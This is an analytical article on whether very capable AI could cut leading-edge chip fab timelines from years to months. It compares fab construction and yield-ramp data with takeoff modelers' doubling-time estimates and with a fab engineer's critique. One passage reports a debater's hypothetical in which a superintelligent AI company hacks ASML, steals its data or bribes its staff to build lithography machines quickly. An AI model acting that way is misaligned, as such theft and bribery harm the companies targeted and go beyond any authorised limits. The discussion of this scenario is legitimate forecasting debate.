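# Could advanced AI build chip factories in months? The dispute between chip practitioners and takeoff modelers

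## How a leading-edge chip factory is built and brought to full output

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, which measure 300 millimeters across in modern plants. The leading edge consists of the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production. At the end of 2026, these are mainly the processes sold as "3-nanometer" and "2-nanometer", names that label generations of technology and no longer match any length on the chip. Most of the chips that train and run AI systems come from leading-edge fabs or from fabs a generation older. Three companies own nearly all of them: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung and Intel.

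A new leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab usually takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp, with "no shortcuts". The ramp is the period between a fab's first wafers and full output at good yield. Some people who study the future of AI think that very capable AI could cut those three to five years to months. If so, AI could speed up a feedback loop in which it helps build the factories that make chips for more AI. Otherwise, the supply of chips would hold that loop back for years.

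### What happens to a wafer

A wafer becomes a set of chips through a long sequence of process steps, each a single operation such as laying down a film a few atoms thick, etching part of it away, washing the wafer, or measuring it. Leading-edge chips take more than a thousand steps, and a mistake in one may not show up until hundreds of steps later.

In lithography, the fab uses light to print a pattern on the wafer that marks where material will stay and where it will be removed. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

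Cycle time is the time one wafer takes to pass through all its process steps. At the leading edge it is months long, and the wafer spends a good part of that time waiting for a free machine.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new process starts with poor yield, because every step can add faults and one fault in the wrong place ruins a chip. Engineers raise yield through learning cycles, in which they run wafers, measure the faults, change the process and run wafers again. If wafers take three months to get through the fab, a fab that waited for finished wafers before every change would get four learning cycles a year, however fast its engineers could think. Fabs learn faster than this by measuring wafers partway through and trying several changes at once. How much further AI could take these methods is in dispute.

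### From bare ground to full output

Herbert Blaschitz is an executive at Exyte, a construction company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. In early 2025, he told an industry symposium that a large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building, and that construction alone takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, Semiconductor Digest reported. He said it takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe to get from permitting and design to the point where wafer production can start. One very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. The most ambitious projects cost much more. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts a new leading-edge fab at $55 billion or more, using Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas as the example.

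The project begins with a site, a design and permits. This stage costs little compared with what follows. Its length varies by country and site, and Blaschitz includes it in his totals. He attributes Taiwan's lead more to its builders' experience and very good supply chain than to paperwork. Because they build fabs so often, they can work from drawings that leave out half of what a Western crew would need.

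The shell and the cleanroom, a sealed hall with almost no dust in the air, are built next. JE Dunn, an American builder, divides fab construction into the base build, then the systems that carry utilities to each tool's position, then tool installation, with each phase dependent on the others. Public figures for how long each phase takes are rough and come largely from companies with something to sell. SupplyICs' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, a parts distributor's blog post, gives 12 to 18 months for the shell and 9 to 12 for the cleanroom. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, a software vendor's guide, also gives 12 to 18 months for the base build, and 6 to 12 for the utility connections.

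The structure of a fab is cheap compared with the systems inside it. Quartz (2026), citing the newsletter Construction Physics, puts air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water at close to two-thirds of a facility's cost. On Blaschitz's numbers, that is between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, which leaves at most $2 billion for everything else in the building. Because a shell costs so little compared with a working fab, a chipmaker can build one early and fill it when demand arrives. Samsung calls this "Shell First". Hornbeck (2026) reports in *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production* that the company has used the head start to pull cleanroom work at its Pyeongtaek site forward by several months.

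Tools account for roughly $15 billion of the cost of a $20 billion fab, on Blaschitz's figures. A large fab holds about 2,000 of them, each with some fifty connections for process materials and utilities. The chipmaker has to order them long before the building is ready for them. An EUV machine arrives 18 to 24 months after the order, according to *Intel’s Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* by Moor Insights & Strategy, an analyst firm with Intel as a client. Before any tool moves in, the fab's staff check that temperature, pressure and humidity hold steady. Most tools then take only hours or days to install and tune, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Lithography machines take much longer, and getting the first group of tools to work together takes months.

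Qualification is the set of tests that a tool, process or chip must pass before the fab uses it for production. SupplyICs allows 12 to 15 months for installing and qualifying the tools, while iFactory allows 6 to 12 months. The main cost during this period comes from expensive tools that bring in no revenue. If the owner writes off $15 billion of tools over five years, as is common in the industry, each month of delay costs about $250 million.

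The first wafers for customers usually come from risk production, a low-volume period in which engineers test the process on ordinary production lines. This period lasts about a year for a brand-new process. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei scheduled risk production of A14, the company's next major process, for 2027 and volume production for 2028. Engineers have less to learn when a fab copies a process already running elsewhere.

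The ramp to full output takes 6 to 12 months according to SupplyICs, but Wei's estimate of one to two years deserves more weight because TSMC has ramped more leading-edge fabs than any other company. TSMC expected the ramp of its 2-nanometer process to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. Its revenue for those six months should be about $100 billion, based on the results and forecast in 张's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"), a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 call. The ramp therefore costs TSMC $3–4 billion in gross profit over that half-year, spread across several fabs.

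At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, for example, construction finished in 2025. TSMC planned to start moving tools in during the third quarter of 2026 and was installing them in October. Volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. If the ramp then takes one to two years, the fab will reach full output in 2028 or 2029, at least three years after the building was ready. The fab will use a 3-nanometer process that TSMC has had in production since 2022. For a new technology, Wei puts the total time at five to seven years, including development, building capacity and the ramp.

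### One fab, world capacity and the industrial base

People who argue about whether AI could speed up chipmaking often slide between three different quantities.

One is the time to build and ramp a single fab, which today is three to five years.

Another is the yearly growth of world chip capacity. In June 2025 the industry association SEMI (2025) forecast that capacity for processes of 7 nanometers and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. At that rate, about 14% a year, capacity doubles in a little over five years. SEMI has since raised its forecasts for equipment spending, so the true rate may be higher. Growth is much slower for chips of all kinds taken together. SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) projects that equipment spending will rise 29% in 2026 and total installed capacity only 5%. The gap arises partly because tools bought this year make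 wafers in later years, and partly because some of the money goes to upgrading existing lines.

The remaining quantity is the time it takes to double the whole industrial base that makes fabs, including the toolmakers, the firms that supply them with mirrors, lasers and pumps, the chemical plants, the builders and the power stations that supply them all. Takeoff modelers, who estimate how fast AI capability and the economy would grow once AI can do most human work, tend to think in doubling times like this one. The choice of quantity matters because an industrial base that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, while capacity that grows 14% a year does not quite double.

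World capacity can grow faster without any single fab being built faster, if companies start more fabs at once. Something like this is happening. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports SEMI's projection that 13 new fabs or production lines will start operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027.

The opposite can also happen. SEMI forecasts 1.16 million leading-edge wafers a month in 2026. Growth of 14% adds about 160,000 wafers a month each year, equal to the output of four fabs the size of Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, which makes roughly 40,000 a month at full ramp, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Suppose that toolmakers can equip exactly four such fabs a year, and that a fab takes two years to build before its tools arrive and two more to install them and reach full output.

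If AI cut each of those two-year spans to six months, a fab would take one year instead of four. Builders could put up shells much faster, but tools would still arrive at the old rate, so any extra shells would stand empty. Fabs that already have their tools would reach full output a year and a half sooner, which would raise world capacity once, by at most six fabs' worth. After that, the world would still add four fabs a year, because tool production would not have increased.

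Whether and how soon anyone could make more tools depends on the industrial base. The time it takes to build one factory puts some limit on how fast that base can double, but it doesn't determine the rate alone, because a hundred factories can be built at the same time if there are enough workers and machines.

### The two camps and the AI they have in mind

On one side of the dispute are takeoff modelers who argue that very capable AI, with robots to act for it, could bring the time for a new fab down to months and double the industry behind it at a pace with no precedent. On the other are practitioners, people who work or have worked in making chips or chip-making tools. Most of those who have answered the modelers expect tools, wafer runs and plain waiting to keep the time at years even with excellent AI. The camps are not uniform. They also often have different machines in mind when they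 write "AI", so that a practitioner can be right about an AI that works like a very fast office full of engineers while a modeler is right about something far stronger. Four assumptions about capability recur:

- Fast digital AI does all computer-based work at about ten times human speed but has no special physical abilities. People still pour the concrete and repair the tools.
- Fast digital AI with capable robots adds machines that can do the manual work of builders and technicians about as well as people do.
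- Vastly superhuman AI is far better than the best human experts at every task, including inventing and running physical technology, but it starts from the tools and factories that exist today.
- Vastly superhuman AI with new manufacturing technology has already developed other ways of making chips, or the machines that make them, and no longer depends on today's tools and their suppliers.

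## The takeoff modelers' case for months rather than years

The modelers argue that labor limits industrial growth today. A country has little reason to double its factories because it could not staff the new ones, so most of its output goes to consumption or to replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could do the mental work and robots the physical work, factories could make their own workforce, and nearly all of their output could go into more factories. Industry would then grow as fast as its machines could make copies of themselves.

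Most published estimates put that copying time at about a year initially. These are averages over all of manufacturing or a whole economy, and none specifically estimates how long a leading-edge fab takes to go from bare ground to full output. The modelers get from a year to months by assuming either that machines and methods improve or that AI is far better than any human expert.

### Forethought's two estimates

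Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates the first doubling in two ways. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that AI thinking is cheap and plentiful, and that physical technology is otherwise at today's level. This is close to fast digital AI with capable robots, except that they also expect the AI running the factories to be smarter than any human manager.

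One estimate treats American manufacturing as a single factory that makes factories. According to official figures for 2022, it had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value (the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought). The note gives these figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, because American factories add $2.6 billion of value in about nine hours. The ratio is the same either way. If all of the added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing would reproduce its stock in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 years, or a little over two.

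Davidson and Hadshar think this estimate is a bit aggressive for present-day technology. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making equipment. They expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for the wages. They guess that putting AI in charge would then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That gives six months to a year, which they report as "roughly 1 year or less".

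So any estimate below two years depends on the factor of two to four, and chipmaking may have less room for that gain than most industries. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI could bring ordinary firms closer to the best ones, which are about three times as productive as the average. But only three companies are at the leading edge of chipmaking, so there are few firms to bring up to standard, and fabs already run day and night. AI would have to beat the best current practice in chipmaking, which Davidson and Hadshar think is possible but cannot measure.

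The other way is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and very good direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar put its production cost at $100,000, which it would earn back in five months.

They don't believe the five months. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory in which someone builds the robot, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of output. If the number of robots doubled every year, the builders would need to double their factories every year too, and the charge on each robot would be ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time it would be five times as high. Suppose the factory accounts for half of the $100,000. Then the doubling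 time T, in years, has to satisfy (in thousands of dollars)

240 × T = 50 + 50 × (10 ÷ T)

and the answer is about a year and a half. It would be two years if the factory accounted for the whole price, and 14 months if it accounted for a quarter.

Building faster also costs more. New factories take one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think the two corrections together imply a doubling time of one to two years. They then halve this, since human thinking may account for half of a robot's cost today, and again get about a year or less. They give this estimate less weight than the one based on manufacturing capital.

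How firmly they hold the result is unclear. In the main text, they estimate that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", but the appendix behind that estimate ends with "a few years". The precedents they cite for goods in heavy demand, such as solar panels and smartphones, doubled about every two years. Neither of their estimates includes anything about chips.

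### Counting what every industry needs

Dividing one industry's capital by its value added leaves out the capital its suppliers need. Factories need steel, for example, and making steel takes ore and power, which require mines and power stations. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounted for this capital using 2017 US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and nothing else about production changed.

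The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Let x be a list of the yearly output of each of 398 industries. Some of that output, Ax, goes into making other goods. Some, Dx, replaces equipment that has worn out. To produce x the industries also need a stock of capital, Bx, and if the economy grows at a rate g it has to add gBx to that stock each year. If nobody consumes anything,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

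All industries can expand in step at only one growth rate, which is the fastest the economy can sustain. Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of equipment, and requires 70 cents' worth of capital. That leaves 40 cents to add to the 70 cents of capital, so the capital grows at 57% a year and doubles in about 15 months.

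Binder's results for the real tables are close to that. The table below converts his growth rates into doubling times in months, adding obstacles one at a time.

| | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
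| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus some consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He expects an automated economy to fall between the two right-hand columns. Consumption makes the most difference, and guessing how much people would consume means guessing about politics and competition more than engineering.

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Binder tried a case in which capital sits idle for two years on average while builders finish a structure and for six months while suppliers deliver equipment. The economy still doubled in 18 months, with plants staffed around the clock but before he added the costlier mining. A two-year average wait corresponds to a building time of about four years, since some of the money is spent at the start and some at the end. So an economy can double every year and a half even if each building takes about four years, as long as it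 starts enough of them.

Binder is more confident in his conclusion than Davidson and Hadshar are in theirs. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he writes that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, and that objections that don't engage with the data "miss the point". He does not assume new technology or superintelligence.

His yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machine tools, metals and construction. Because today's economy does not, he expects its total output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The automated part of the economy would grow much faster, but from almost nothing.

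### How a year becomes months

Binder gets a doubling time below a year by letting production methods change. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he removes offices, driver's cabs and everything else that exists only because people work there. He brings average plants closer to the best ones and replaces equipment made to last 30 years with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also lets industries return to methods from as early as 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery and so are worthwhile once labor is nearly free. His central estimate then becomes a doubling time of four to eight months, without new technology.

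Some of these steps have little evidence behind them. Binder's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get are ballpark figures that he asked an AI model to supply. The older methods don't help with leading-edge chips, because nobody was making chips in 1947.

Davidson and Hadshar argue from learning curves instead. Goods usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them, and economists measure this by how many times output must double before the cost halves. Computer hardware and similar goods take between 1 and 2.5 doublings, and the economy as a whole takes about 3. If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much to produce, a given stock of them can copy itself twice as fast. They expect the copying speed to double after one to five doublings of output.

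Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, and that each one after it is shorter by the same proportion.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until a doubling takes six months | Time until a doubling takes three months | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 64 times |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 1,024 times |

In the middle row, industry reaches three-month doublings only when it is already 64 times its starting size. The first fabs after full automation would therefore go up in an economy that still doubled about once a year, and fabs built in months would come only after industry had grown far beyond its present size. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings than people do to halve costs, which would move the outcome toward the top row. That seems likely,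 though there is no data on it.

Davidson and Hadshar also list a figure for Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing power, where costs halved after only a fifth of a doubling. It would be a mistake to apply this figure to fabs, because computing became cheaper when engineers fitted more transistors onto each wafer, while the fabs themselves became more expensive with almost every generation. Cheaper transistors would give AI more computing power from the same fabs, but they wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build a fab.

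Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines that copy themselves could double in number, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, though nobody forecasts them for the first years.

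Delays also bite harder as growth speeds up. Binder shows why with a simple model in which new capital comes into use only after a delay. If capital would grow at a rate a without any delay, then with a delay of τ years it grows at the rate g that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

If each new machine could start work at once, machines with a = 10 would double every 25 days. With a six-month delay, they would double every three months. With a four-year delay, they would double only about once a year, however clever the AI that runs them. An economy can therefore double about once a year despite slow construction, but doubling every few months requires construction that takes months.

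### What the modelers say about chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published two months before Davidson and Hadshar's note, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. AI could write better AI software, where the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months. It could design better chips, but fabs would need many months to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips. Or AI and robots could build more chip factories, which has the longest delay because "it takes years to build new fabs".

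The piece says these delays might shrink as AI improves the technology, but does not estimate by how much. In the scenario that depends most on chip production, the delays mean that progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, then speeds up until the doubling time is months or less. Forethought gives a roughly 80% chance that building more fabs alone would make AI progress accelerate, if regulation and other human obstacles did not prevent it. Progress could still start slowly under this estimate, which only covers whether it would accelerate.

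In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Rob Wiblin suggested to Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have shaped much of this debate, that some people might intuitively doubt that fabs could be built much faster, even with plenty of robots. Shulman replied that ASML and TSMC expand far more slowly than they could because investments on that scale are very risky if demand falls. If every new chip earned an enormous return, the companies would have no reason to hold back. Other companies with complex products have grown by 30% or 50% a year for many years. At those rates output doubles in 1.7 to 2.6 years, compared with a little over five at the 14% that SEMI forecast for leading-edge capacity.

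He also argued that AI could ease the shortage of skilled workers. A chip company that wants to grow quickly has to find, relocate and train people, and it will have to fire them if demand disappears. AI with the abilities of the best engineers could direct ordinary workers step by step, and they would do the physical work until there were enough robots. Shulman also expects AI that understands every tool in the supply chain to find improvements throughout it. It would keep suppliers working around the clock and choose designs that are quick to build, even if they would be less efficient over ten years.

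Shulman gave no figure for how long a fab would take. He said a skeptic who thought present technology was already close to its limits might argue for doubling times of one, two or four years for machines in general, but he thought that case was difficult to make. His point about risk has since had a partial test. Demand for AI chips is now very strong, yet SEMI expects spending on fab equipment to grow far faster than capacity in 2026. This doesn't refute him, because capacity lags spending, but it does suggest that raising wafer output takes a while even when investors have confidence and money.

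Binder's tables include the chip industry only as one of hundreds of industries. One reader told him that doubling leading-edge chip output every year might well be the main bottleneck. Binder replied in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he was skeptical but hadn't investigated it in detail. He argued that chips are a small part of the capital a self-copying economy needs, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more at once. The reader was not convinced that money could do this for such a complex industry. Another reader suggested that EUV machines might be hard to multiply quickly but that older kinds of chips would be much easier, which would leave AI with plenty of less efficient chips.

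Suppose that chip capacity doubles every year by building more fabs at once, and that each fab takes four years from groundbreaking to full output. Capacity must then grow 16-fold in four years, so for each working fab, 15 must already be under construction. An economy could afford that if chips were a small enough share of it. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centers account for only half a percent of output, although he notes that the drag could be strong if AI needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes.

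Tables of this kind can't settle whether ASML and its suppliers could make enough machines for all those fabs. They describe American industry in 2017, before any fab used EUV machines in volume production. The data on capital come in about 70 broad groups, so Binder had to give chip fabs the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of their group, although a leading-edge fab needs far more equipment than a plant that assembles electronics. Within each industry, the tables also count only dollars, so a dollar's worth of wafer-cleaning equipment counts the same as a dollar's worth of EUV machine. This is harmless in an estimate for the whole economy, but it hides the shortage that chip practitioners worry about.

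Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital could hold back growth in everything else if it gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and has no substitute. They don't say whether this applies to chipmaking tools. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

The appendix to the third part of Binder's series gives the most chip-specific numbers in any of these models. He gives advanced wafers a cycle time of 90 days and adds a further delay for getting a finished fab into production. He assumes that AI would cut both to about a third, and he lists "fab yield curves" among the physical limits that it could not remove altogether. He excludes order backlogs, because a customer who waits two years for a machine may spend most of that time waiting for other customers' machines to be built.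 The reduction to a third is an assumption that he applies across most of manufacturing rather than a finding about fabs.

Binder doesn't work out what his assumptions imply for a single fab, but we can make a rough estimate. At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, full output comes two to three years after the first tools arrive. A third of that is 8 to 12 months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up a large industrial building in three to six months. Adding the two gives 11 to 18 months for a leading-edge fab, instead of three to five years, provided that the tools are ready when the building is. That would be much faster, but it is still closer to a year than to a few months.

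### Going around ASML

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a much stronger claim from a much stronger assumption. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output. When the two debated this in the LessWrong thread on the paper, Davidson raised ASML as an obstacle. He argued that the leading AI company would move faster with help from ASML and TSMC, and that those two companies could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a rival.

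Kokotajlo did not think this would change much. He imagined a company that alone had superintelligence. It could hack ASML to steal its data, buy ASML outright, or bribe ASML's employees to switch sides. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enough money to supply the company instead. He wrote that the company then "could build their own machines in less than six months".

He introduced the six-month figure with "I bet" and did not break it down into steps. He called the industrial part of *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident best guess". He also gave a probability between 5% and 50% to superintelligence designing and building nanobots in under three months. That scenario involves vastly superhuman AI and new manufacturing technology, and it would make today's fabs more or less irrelevant.

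Davidson agreed with the 5% figure and agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the AI company. But he doubted that hacking would work. Companies like ASML already protect against hacking by keeping data on machines with no internet connection, and some of what they know is only in people's heads. He thought going to the suppliers would take many months, even for a newcomer far more efficient than ASML, because ASML built up its factories from many years of the suppliers' output.

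Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kokotajlo says less than six months and Davidson says many months, but neither says years. Davidson is more doubtful about how soon fast growth would begin. He finds it "hard to know" whether, within a few months of an explosion in AI software, physical capital would be doubling in under three months. He thinks this is more plausible if the explosion comes late, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

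Even if Kokotajlo is right, six months would be enough to produce lithography machines but not a working fab. ASML supplies only some of a fab's tools. The company would still have to get the rest, make them work together and raise the yield, and if those steps took as long as they do now, its first fab would need more than two years. So his claim supports faster fab building only if superintelligence can also learn a manufacturing process from very few wafers, which he presumably thinks it can. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by a chip engineer, assumes a more limited AI that takes over a fab's office work, with planning done ten times as fast and engineering perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

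## The chip practitioners' case that years remain

That chip engineer is John Coleman, who explains in *John Coleman's Shortform* that he develops and deploys AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States. He had done this work for more than three years when he published the post on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2026. It is the fullest public answer to the modelers from someone who works in a fab. He used an AI model heavily for the research and drafting, though he says he checked every line, and the views are his own, not Samsung's.

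### What fast digital AI would leave unchanged

Coleman supposes that fast digital AI arrives tomorrow, then adds capable humanoid robots to see whether they would change the answer. He concludes that leading-edge capacity would grow 16.8% to 18.2% a year, instead of the 14% SEMI expects. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%. Both ranges multiply the present growth rate by 1.2 and 1.3, so his "20–30%" is an increase in the growth rate, not in the number of chips.

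The table below compares his range with SEMI's forecast and with capacity that doubles every year, roughly the rate the modelers expect at first for industry as a whole.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI's forecast | 14% | 5.3 years | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| Coleman, low end | 16.8% | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.7 times |
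| Coleman, high end | 18.2% | 4.1 years | 1.7 times | 5.3 times |
| Yearly doubling | 100% | 1 year | 8 times | 1,024 times |

After three years, the world would have 8–11% more leading-edge capacity with Coleman's AI than without it. Yearly doubling would give it more than five times as much.

He reaches this conclusion even though he thinks AI would speed up engineering so much that office work would no longer hold anything up. AI would trace defects to their causes sooner and catch problems before they ruined large batches of wafers, which is what Coleman works on. Better scheduling would take three to six months off construction, and better teaching would end the shortage of technicians.

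Four constraints would remain:

- ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. Its suppliers have limits of their own, and grinding the optics takes time. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with setup in the fab.
- Raising yield would still require learning cycles with real wafers, which have taken one to two years at the leading edge.
- Some physical and chemical processes take as long as they take. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.
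- Crews have to put up the building, which takes 18 to 38 months today. Bad weather delays them, and they can't install tools in a structure that isn't finished.

The logic behind this list is easy to write down, though Coleman doesn't do so. If a project contains M months of thinking and P months of physical work and waiting, one after the other, and AI thinks s times as fast as people, then the project takes

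P + M ÷ s

months. Suppose a fab takes four years and one of those years is thinking. With AI that thinks ten times as fast, it would take a little over 37 months. With AI that thinks a thousand times as fast, it would take 36. So it hardly matters to Coleman's argument whether the speedup is ten or a thousand. To bring the same fab down to one year by faster thinking alone, thinking would have to account for at least three of the four years.

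Modelers can reply that better thinking also shrinks P, for example if AI could simulate the process well enough to find the right settings without running wafers. The best part of Coleman's case is his answer that a change in step 50 might cause defects in step 350, and nobody has a model that captures all the interactions between steps. A defect can have several causes at once. Some failures appear only in volume production, so a pattern that works on test wafers may fail when the fab runs a thousand wafers a day. The fab's sensors may also miss the signal that would explain a fault, and engineers keep discovering kinds of defect that they had no reason to include in a simulation. Even an AI that analyzed every measurement perfectly could therefore have to wait for more wafers to get the data it needs.

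Coleman thinks robots would add little because fabs already process wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. He estimates that perfectly reliable humanoid robots would raise output by less than one percent, by reducing scrap and improving yield. They would also need months of testing, because a robot that put the wrong seal in an expensive tool could cause enormous losses. He considers capable humanoids "extremely unlikely" within ten years, largely because of what his robotics professor told him. His employer, Samsung, seems more hopeful. Notebookcheck's *Samsung to use humanoid robots and agentic AI* reports that the company wants humanoid robots in its factories by 2030. Samsung also makes phones and appliances, though, so the plan may not include work inside fabs.

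Coleman considers what robots could do inside a fab or on its building site, but not robots that work for ASML's suppliers or build more factories for mirrors, lasers and pumps. Most of the growth in the modelers' estimates comes from robots like these, which expand the fab's supply chain. Coleman's scenario is closer to the first of Forethought's three stages, in which AI directs human workers. Fully autonomous robot factories come later in Forethought's account.

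### What would change his mind

Coleman is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks. He is much less confident about what AI will be able to do, and he says that he is probably wrong about specific timelines, because chip companies keep much of the relevant data secret. He names five findings that would move him toward the modelers:

- AI predicts yield accurately without physical wafer runs.
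- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Someone finds a way to bring concrete to full strength in hours.
- AI discovers a way of printing fine patterns that avoids EUV and that factories can quickly produce at scale.
- Another industry with complex physical systems turns out to have used automation to do away with repeated physical testing.

Of these, concrete matters least, because a month of curing is a small part of a project that lasts years, and crews can often work on other parts of the site while it sets. Output of EUV machines matters far more, but going from 65 to 200 in two years means growth of 75% a year, or a doubling time of about 15 months. Coleman would therefore wait for toolmakers to grow almost as fast as the modelers predict before he accepted that they could. Growth of 30% a year would already prove his own estimate of 18.2%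 wrong.

The tests for simulation and for other industries can be met only if physical trials disappear, but the modelers need less than that. Aircraft makers still use wind tunnels, but less than they did before computers could simulate airflow. If AI halved the number of learning cycles a new fab needed, the ramp would be much shorter, even if engineers still ran many wafers.

Coleman sees no plausible route to any of the five. But he is judging an AI that does today's office work very fast, and people who talk about vastly superhuman AI mean one that could do things like predict yield accurately or replace EUV. He also leaves open a fast takeoff in under a year without extra chips, because AI might find much better algorithms for existing chips.

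### How far the numbers support him

Coleman calls the 20–30% figure "ultimately a guess", based on his experience and on reading about how long fabs take to scale up. He doesn't derive it from the savings he expects at each stage, but readers can check whether the two are consistent.

If capacity grows 14% a year and AI brings every fab into production a few months sooner, the whole growth curve shifts earlier by the same number of months. To gain the 8–11% that Coleman's growth rates imply after three years, each fab would have to start seven to ten months sooner. He expects to save three to six months on construction and gives no figure for the ramp, where AI would help with defects. If AI saved another four months there and the tools also arrived sooner, his guess would be about right for the first three years.

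A saving of this kind raises capacity only once. To build the lead over SEMI's forecast that his growth rates imply after ten years, fabs would have to start 22 to 33 months sooner, far more than the savings he describes. The alternative is for toolmakers to expand faster, which he thinks they mostly can't do. His reasoning therefore supports a one-time gain better than a lasting rise in growth to 17% or 18%.

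He is also unclear about the period he means. He sets out to ask how AI would affect chip production over the next decade, but his 20–30% estimate is for the next two or three years. Few modelers would object to a small effect in that time, because the fabs that will add output by then are mostly under construction already. The disagreement is about the later years, when the industries that supply the fabs would have had time to grow.

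Coleman also gives inconsistent figures for EUV machines, writing in one place that ASML ships about 65 per quarter and in another that it makes about 65 a year. The yearly figure is almost certainly right. At his price of about $300 million each, 65 a quarter would cost $78 billion a year. That is more than the $60–64 billion TSMC budgeted in July 2026 for all of its capital spending that year, including buildings and every other kind of tool. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, since he never calculates anything from the number.

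A bigger weakness is that most of his constraints are delays, which determine how long one fab takes but not how many fabs companies can build at once. In Binder's model, an economy can double about once a year despite a four-year delay, so even if slow construction and slow wafer runs meant that every fab took four years, world capacity could still grow faster than 18%. The four to five months it takes to assemble an EUV machine is also a delay, because ASML could assemble more machines at once if it had the space, staff and parts. Coleman's case for low growth therefore depends on the supply of parts expanding slowly. He says that specialized suppliers would need time to scale up, but he doesn't say how much.

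His case is stronger for a single fab. On his figures, construction would still take one to three years after AI had improved the scheduling. Raising the yield has taken another one to two years, and AI would have to shorten that stage drastically to change the total much. Together the two stages would take two to five years, minus any time AI saved on yield. If AI does only office work, building a leading-edge fab in months looks infeasible.

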